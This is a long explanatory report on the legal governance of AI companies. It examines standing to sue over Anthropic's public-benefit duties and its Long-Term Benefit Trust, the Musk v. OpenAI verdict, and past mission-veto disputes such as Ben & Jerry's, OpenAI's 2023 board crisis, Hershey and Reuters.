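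People who own no stock can't bring this suit, even if the directors' decision injured them. Under Delaware law, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit, and without shares they can't count towards the threshold. Someone harmed by a model might still sue over that harm, but that suit would not be about how Anthropic's directors balanced its mission against profit.

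Buying shares after the decision often won't work either. A plaintiff suing on the company's behalf must normally have owned stock at the time of the conduct being challenged. A campaign group would therefore need to own some stock before the decision and, perhaps together with allies, at least $2 million worth when it sued.

The threshold also appears to exclude the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its single share is far below 2% and has no economic rights, so it presumably has no market value. Anthropic created the trust to protect its mission, but the trust could not sue the directors for ignoring that mission, even though a hedge fund with $2 million in stock could. The trust would instead have to replace directors or find a stockholder willing to sue. The OpenAI Foundation meets the threshold because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group.

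The threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. Someone with one share can still sue if the company miscounts a stockholder vote or breaks a term of the certificate that protects that share.

Winning a balancing case is much harder than meeting the threshold, because judges defer to informed directors who have no conflict of interest. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts say that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A plaintiff's best evidence may be the report that a PBC sends its stockholders at least every two years, which must include the board's objectives, the standards it adopted and facts about the company's progress. A stockholder could use the report to show that the company missed its own targets, although directors can miss a target without having ignored it.

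Directors are also unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest and fails to balance the three interests is not considered disloyal or in bad faith. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Plaintiffs can mainly hope for a court order that stops the decision or makes the board reconsider it.

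A stockholder who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can also bring this suit, arguing that directors neglected financial interests. Investors may have more reason to bring that case than one defending the mission, because winning could raise the value of their shares.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement?

When a trustee misbehaves, the trust's beneficiaries can normally sue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries, so its trust agreement gives the right to sue to Anthropic and to certain groups of long-standing stockholders.

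Morley and colleagues don't say how much stock such a group needs or how long the group must have held it. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, as Rijo reports, so stockholders can now look up both requirements and see whether the terms have changed since 2023. The trust has an administrative trustee in Delaware, whose main job is to make sure that the trust is subject to Delaware law and courts.

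Anthropic and its stockholders are more likely to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who neglect safety. If the trustees appointed directors who halted a profitable model, both the company and its stockholders would have a financial reason to go to court. If the trustees left a board seat empty for a year, the managers might welcome the vacancy, because the trust could lose its majority. Some stockholders might sue over the vacancy to protect the mission, but the 2023 account mentions nobody who represents the public. An attorney general might claim a role by arguing that the trust is charitable, but that would be difficult because the trust's purpose also includes stockholders' financial interests.

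The trust agreement matters less if Anthropic breaks its promises to the trust, because the trustees would then sue as holders of the Class T stock or under their contracts with the company. They would need to pay lawyers, and their main source of money is Anthropic, which could call a lawsuit against itself an unreasonable expense.

### Why a court can stop a deal more easily than undo it

A plaintiff who can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, which freezes the deal until the court decides the case. Delaware's test closely resembles the one for a permanent injunction, but the plaintiff only has to show that it will probably win. The judge can require a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake, and a small foundation might struggle to post a bond for a multibillion-dollar merger. If the closing is only days away, the judge can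 issue a temporary restraining order, which pauses the deal briefly while both sides prepare their arguments.

After a merger closes, the plaintiff can ask the court to rescind it. A veto holder has a better chance than most, because it can argue that the merger was never valid without its consent. But rescission may not undo all of the merger's effects. Suppose a rival has bought Tern for $5.5 billion. Thousands of former stockholders have been paid, and some have spent the money. The rival's engineers have studied Tern's models and copied their weights. A judge can order the rival to return the company and delete the copies, but the engineers will still know what they learned.

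Damages would not help the Tern Foundation, because on paper the merger made it $15 million richer. The foundation could claim that the veto itself had value, but the golden share produces no income and has no market price from which to calculate that value.

In *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders who lose their shares in a merger generally can't continue a suit on the company's behalf. If a merger paid Anthropic's stockholders cash for their shares, it would normally end any balancing suit they had brought on the company's behalf. They could still challenge the merger itself if it violated their own rights.

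A right without early notice may therefore be worthless. The Court of Chancery decided the *Gunderson* case quickly, but still took 33 days, which is longer than the 21 days' notice that OpenAI must give California's attorney general. The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained gave Anthropic's trust only five days' notice of some sales.

A right to notice is also a weak basis for a lawsuit. Once Anthropic has given the trust five days' notice, it has kept that promise, and the trustees need some other legal objection to stop the sale. If Anthropic gives no notice, the trustees may learn of the sale only after it closes. Even if they found out in time and won an injunction, it might delay the sale by only five days.

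### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could enforce OpenAI's mission. He had no stock in OpenAI and no consent right, but he had given it $38 million in its early years. He argued that this money created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by enriching its leaders and investors.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. Three of his claims reached trial: that OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, breached a charitable trust, that they unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft aided the breach. OpenAI's lawyers replied that OpenAI had made no commitment to remain a nonprofit in return for his donations, and that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit arm, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

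In late 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025. She thought the evidence on whether his donations had created a charitable trust was too evenly balanced to show that he would probably win. But she accepted that a conversion using a charity's money could do irreparable harm if a trust existed, and she offered an early trial.

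The trial took place after the restructuring, and the new structure was almost seven months old when the jury gave its verdict. Musk was asking the judge to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. He had lost the chance to stop the restructuring because of uncertainty about the trust. If he had won at trial, the judge would have had to decide whether to take apart a company valued at $852 billion.

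OpenAI also challenged Musk's standing because he had given some of the money through intermediaries. In January 2026 the judge rejected that argument, noting that many donors give this way and that OpenAI's approach would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. This ruling may be the most useful part of the case for future donors, although other courts don't have to follow it.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from his federal complaint, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, which he added in November 2024, was November 2021. International Business Times Australia's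 *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the jurors placed any harm to Musk before these dates.

The main factual dispute was what Musk knew. He testified that he understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Gold and Delouya quote her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

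Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. An xAI appeal that reached that court over the summer concerns a separate trade secrets case. No court is known to have changed the May judgment.

The verdict left OpenAI's restructuring in place but did not establish that it was lawful. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that the court did not have to settle whether OpenAI broke its founding commitments. Two law professors had testified that the for-profit arm created a great deal of value for the nonprofit, but the jury didn't need to decide whether that made the arrangement acceptable.

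Musk has a point that a time limit on suing doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promises. But the limit has a reason, because investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI and employees built careers there while he waited. The pension fund in the Moelis case also lost because it waited too long to sue.

When an organization changes gradually, a donor can't easily judge the deadline to sue. If Musk had sued in 2020, soon after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that profits were capped. By 2024 the harm was easier to describe, but the jury decided that he had known enough three years earlier.

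The October 2025 recapitalization was a new event, so a lawsuit challenging it directly would have a new deadline. A donor would still have to prove that a trust existed. California's attorney general doesn't face the same problem with standing, and state law gives him ten years to enforce a charitable trust. He was not a party to Musk's case, so the verdict doesn't bind him. But he promised not to object to the recapitalization, so before he could ask a court to undo it, he would probably have to show that OpenAI had misled him or broken the agreement.

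## What happened when mission vetoes were tested?

Musk had no veto when he went to court, but people at a handful of other companies have used a veto, or something close to one, against an owner, a chief executive or a buyer. Few of these companies have anything to do with AI, but their disputes are the best available evidence of how such powers work when challenged.

| Company | Power held | Dispute | Outcome |
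|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2026 | Independent directors could block some uses of the brand | Sales in Israeli settlements | Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, and the directors later lost their seats |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive | Altman's dismissal | Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left |
| DeepMind, 2014–2021 | An ethics agreement, but no independence from Google | Whether DeepMind could become legally independent | Google ended the talks |
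| Hershey, 2002 | A charitable trust held most of the votes, and the attorney general could sue it | The trust's plan to sell the company | A judge froze the sale, and the trustees dropped it |
| Reuters, 2007–2008 | One share could outvote all the others to protect editorial independence | A takeover by Thomson | The trustees consented, and the share survived |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | A foundation held most of the votes | How many directors to replace | Seven directors left |

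### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, and to get the deal accepted a board that it could not control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, describes the terms.

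Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the other two and the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand. Their clearest veto was over the trademark. A majority could stop the chief executive from licensing or using it in a way that they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Under the terms, they had no comparable veto over a sale of the company.

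For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever kept it open because the directors objected.

The public dispute concerned Avi Zinger, who had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to those sales, but Zinger continued, apparently because Israeli law barred him from refusing to sell in particular places. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive had added a line to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that the line did not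 represent their position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, when his license had six months left, Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the settlements, including the Hebrew name. He didn't get the English trademarks.

The directors sued Unilever on July 5, after the transfer had closed. A federal judge refused to freeze the arrangement because the directors had not shown irreparable harm. The parties settled that December, so no court decided whether the transfer had violated the directors' veto. In the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had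 blocked donations and political statements.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in which it kept 19.9%. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, and a retroactive nine-year term limit removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the owner had appointed.

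The former directors challenged those changes. The charity that Ben & Jerry's funds has joined the lawsuit, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum says its changes comply with the merger agreement. On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of the case against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). A week later, Wells-Spackman quoted Cohen in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (2026) as saying that the fight was about the company's "heart and soul".

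The directors had a formal veto, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the money. When they refused to renew a licence, Unilever got around the refusal with a different transaction. Its successor then used the bylaws to remove them, which suggests that rules on directors' terms and qualifications need as much protection as the veto itself. If a court restores the directors, the outcome will be less bleak, though they will still have spent months without their seats.

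van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reached a more favourable view of the board. She found that its formal control rights had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission much better than contractual commitments. Her article came out before the directors lost their seats, so the ending counts against it, but the board did last for 25 years. She also thinks that the founders gave up their best protection when they sold the company.

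The case provides little evidence about a veto over a sale. Ben & Jerry's could be spun off without the board's approval, and the dispute that destroyed the relationship was about where one licensee sold ice cream.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more authority than the directors of Ben & Jerry's. It managed the whole business, and OpenAI had warned investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the operating company, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

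Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to dismiss Altman. On November 22 the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

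Neither Microsoft nor the employees had the legal power to reverse the decision. The directors could have kept Shear, but they might have been left with only about 70 employees. The staff also had money at stake. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that they held equity in a company valued at more than $80 billion, and that the crisis threatened that valuation.

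A veto over a merger is easier to use in one respect, because the holder can refuse without the staff's cooperation. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff could have given Microsoft most of what an acquisition would have, without the board's consent. Microsoft used a similar method at Inflection four months later. A foundation that blocks a sale could therefore still lose the engineers to the buyer.

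The episode's lessons about safety are less clear. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly out of concern that Altman was releasing products too hastily, but accept that personal dislike may have played a part. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The old board also explained its decision poorly, so the case doesn't show how employees would respond to a clear warning about a dangerous model.

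### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind tried to get independence after it had been sold. Google bought the London AI developer in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement would put that board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. This could have given the board great power, but DeepMind might never create such a system, or the parties might never agree that it had.

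DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure, including one resembling a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

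DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned it and paid for its research, and Google's corporate group had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they could not have taken the company's computers or code. In 2014 they could have refused to sell without a binding veto, but by the time they asked for independence, Google would have had to give up control it already had.

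DeepMind never had the veto it wanted, so its experience is evidence about when to ask for a veto, not how well one works. The public account also relies heavily on unnamed sources, and neither side has published the ethics agreement.

### The sale of Hershey that a court stopped

At Hershey, the trustees responsible for the charitable mission decided in 2002 to sell the chocolate company. Milton Hershey had left his controlling shares to a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children. The trust held about 77% of the votes, and more than half its wealth was in Hershey stock, so the trustees wanted to spread the risk.

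In 2002 the trustees of the charitable trust that controlled Hershey Foods explored selling the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a state court to stop them, arguing that a sale could harm the town of Hershey, where the company was the main employer. In September a judge granted a preliminary injunction. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 against a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, and an appeals court upheld the injunction. The legislature later required trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company, and allowed him to ask a court to review the sale.

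Fisher had no veto, but he sued before the trustees signed a deal, so the judge only had to preserve the existing arrangement. The case is encouraging for anyone relying on California's attorney general to intervene in a sale of OpenAI. It also shows that acting early matters more than having a strong final remedy.

But his intervention may not have served the trust's purpose. In a 2008 *Columbia Law Review* article, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that Hershey's stock, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by almost 12% when the trustees abandoned it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Roughly $850 million of that loss fell on the trust, which could have used the money to educate more children.

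Fisher was running for governor, and the town he was protecting had many voters. Share prices can't measure everything the town stood to lose, so the study doesn't prove that he was wrong. But the case doesn't show that an attorney general would act as quickly to protect an AI safety commitment, where no factory or local workforce is at stake.

### Reuters and Novo Nordisk

The news agency Reuters has had a mission veto alongside ordinary investors since it listed its shares in 1984. A separate company run by trustees holds a single founders share, which lets it outvote every other shareholder if anyone tries to take control or change the provisions that protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. Reuters also barred any one investor from holding 15% or more of its shares.

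In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters in a deal that would give Thomson's controlling family about 53% of the combined company. The trustees could have refused, but they waived the 15% ownership limit, and Thomson agreed that the whole group would adopt the agency's principles and keep a founders share. The chair of the trustees argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive.

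The Reuters founders share still exists, so it has succeeded if survival is the measure. Its holders passed their hardest test by making a bargain, and nobody can know whether Reuters would have been more independent if they had refused. They also had a strong bargaining position, because a news agency's customers pay for accurate and unbiased reporting. An AI developer's customers may value safety too, but not necessarily enough to wait six months for a new model.

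The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes and 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, so nobody can take over the company without the foundation's agreement. In 2025, after the company lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the directors thought wise. Seven directors, including the chair, left, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair.

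The foundation won easily because it had the votes and didn't need to persuade a judge or rely on a list of consent rights. But it was demanding better business results, as any large investor might have done. Fried and Reiter explain that its purposes are to give Novo Nordisk a stable base and to fund medical research and other good causes. It relies on the company's dividends for nearly all of that funding, so its mission rarely conflicts with profit.

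### What research on foundation-owned companies can tell us

Denmark has the most useful data because foundations control many of its large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. In 1996 Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied the country's 300 largest companies, comparing those owned by foundations with family-owned and widely held ones. He found no sign that the foundation-owned companies performed worse. In 2018 he and three colleagues reported that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than others.

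In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies tended to do better financially when the foundations that owned them kept some distance from their management, for example by having fewer people on both boards. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the Foundation's directors also serve on OpenAI Group's board. The comparison is only suggestive, since Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, not whether a foundation could refuse a profitable risk.

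These results have a serious selection problem. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and often because they expect it to last. If founders donate only exceptionally sturdy companies, those companies will last longer than the rest even if foundation ownership has no effect. Comparing companies of similar age and size helps, but researchers can't observe everything a founder knew. A later sample of foundation-owned companies may also miss those that a foundation sold or allowed to fail.

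The research is still useful evidence against the claim that a company needs profit-seeking owners in control to do well. It is much less informative about mission vetoes at AI developers, because the typical Danish foundation wants its company to make money and gives much of that money away.

### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Most critics of these structures worry that the people protecting the mission will do too little, because they may give in to investors, founders, business partners or employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that these people may also do too much. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" because the guardians choose their own successors and can override investors.

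They first argue that the guardians have weak incentives to do their job well. Investors can usually replace directors who waste their money, and can tie managers' pay to the share price. Nobody can replace the guardians in this way, and there is no comparable measure of "benefiting humanity" to tie their pay to. The guardians may therefore use other people's money to pursue a personal view of the mission, and may do it badly.

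Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that had both profit-seeking investors and guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude the clothing company Patagonia and the engineering group Bosch because neither has outside investors of this kind. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them also want profits.

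Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI caused "double trouble": they harmed or endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in the settlements, but their attempt left Zinger with permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive they distrusted, but he stayed and most of them left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later founded competing companies.

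The paper is more favourable to Anthropic because a supermajority of its stockholders could remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers, an override Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They expect the trustees to avoid provoking investors into using it. They also note that the trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, so its trustees never have to ignore profit. Before the listing, certain decisions needed the support of 61% of the directors or of one whom investors had elected, so the trust's four seats out of seven (57%) were not enough on their own.

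Fried and Reiter don't predict another crisis at OpenAI soon. The current directors are different people, and they know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But the structure may outlast them, and their successors could behave as unpredictably as those at Ben & Jerry's did after two quiet decades. In a summary of the paper, Fried and Reiter say they expect any future company with guardians to copy Anthropic's override. Fried also told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreements if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

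### How strong is the argument?

Fried and Reiter are right that a body that can stop a company from doing something harmful can also stop it from doing something useful, and that good intentions don't guarantee good judgement. Discussions of AI governance often neglect this danger. But the evidence Fried and Reiter give is much weaker than their confident language about "fiascos" suggests.

Even if these three companies were a random sample, two failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). They are not a random sample, because the definition leaves out companies whose mission and profits don't conflict. Reuters is a difficult case for that definition because its trustees can overrule investors to protect editorial independence, and the arrangement has survived for more than 40 years. Fried and Reiter could reply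 that unbiased news is good business, but so was Ben & Jerry's activism for much of the company's history.

The losses at Unilever are also hard to attribute to the ice cream dispute. According to the paper, Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period, and Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever was then worth about $150 billion, and it published disappointing results around the time of the announcement. One of the paper's sources attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Another connects the chief executive's departure with a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK and with the arrival of an activist investor. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and took up its attention, but nobody has shown that it caused a $10 billion loss. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected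 with one of the disputes in the paper.

OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided disaster, and by March 2026 the company was worth about ten times as much as before Altman's dismissal. The damage to safety is uncertain, because Sutskever and Murati left months later and might have left anyway. Both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

The two failures involved powers that differ from a veto over a sale. Ben & Jerry's directors could intervene in licensing and political messages, which gave them many occasions to quarrel with Unilever. OpenAI's board ran the entire business. A golden share that covers only a merger and a change of mission gives its holder far fewer chances to overreach. It could still cost investors a great deal of money if the holder blocked an offer, but they would know about that risk when they bought their shares.

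OpenAI's crisis fits the older criticism at least as well. The directors acted boldly for five days and then lost to people with money at stake. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in the *Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate the industry. Fried and Reiter draw on the same events to recommend caution about giving guardians power, but the directors' problem was that they had too little support to make their legal power effective.

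The argument is weakest on the override. Fried and Reiter expect investors to use it only against trustees who behave unreasonably, and not "when humanity is actually at risk". This assumes that investors can tell the difference and would act on it even at great financial cost to themselves, but companies appoint guardians because they doubt this. Suppose the trustees think a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while investors think the chance is close to zero and expect $100 billion from releasing it. The investors will sincerely regard a delay as unreasonable, and trustees who know this may not ask for one.

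Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the override makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little. They accept this risk partly because they think one careful company achieves little while its competitors take the opportunities it gives up. This worry is reasonable, but it counts against any costly safety measure a single developer takes, including one that investors freely support.

The listing has also made Fried and Reiter's account of Anthropic out of date. In May 2026 each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company, and Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute them and make the override easier for other investors to use. On Mowshowitz's reading, the override now belongs to the founders and employees instead. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in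 running the company. Fried and Reiter valued the override mainly because it protected outside investors from the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, it no longer does, and those investors would have to rely on the founders for that protection.

### How far can Anthropic's trust act?

When OpenAI's crisis broke, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to Time, he told them it could not. His answer was reassuring for investors, but it would worry anyone who wanted the trust to be able to remove a reckless chief executive.

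Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point. In an article carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación, he says the trust cannot manage the company or make the directors' everyday decisions. If it disagrees with the directors, it has to go to the effort of removing them, and it "may not be able to remove a majority" because it cannot replace the seventh director on its own.

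Gadinis sees more value in Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. He says that when Musk took over Twitter in 2022, his offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors had to accept it, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner for a public forum. This somewhat overstates the duty of an ordinary Delaware board, but the trust's directors could openly cite the mission if they turned down a very high price for Anthropic.

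In the conference slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), Gadinis argues that in all these structures, a company's legal form determines who has authority over safety but not how they should use it. Gadinis also notes that Anthropic's trust "has never been stress-tested". Fried says much the same, and told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

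Gadinis also thinks the pressure on a listed company to be open may prove as powerful as the trust, because investors will ask more questions and Anthropic will want to keep their confidence. A listed American company generally has to announce a director's departure within four business days, so the trustees could no longer replace a director quietly. The publicity might help them if they had a good reason to intervene, but it would also give founders, employees and investors an early chance to organize against them, as OpenAI's staff did against its board over a single weekend.
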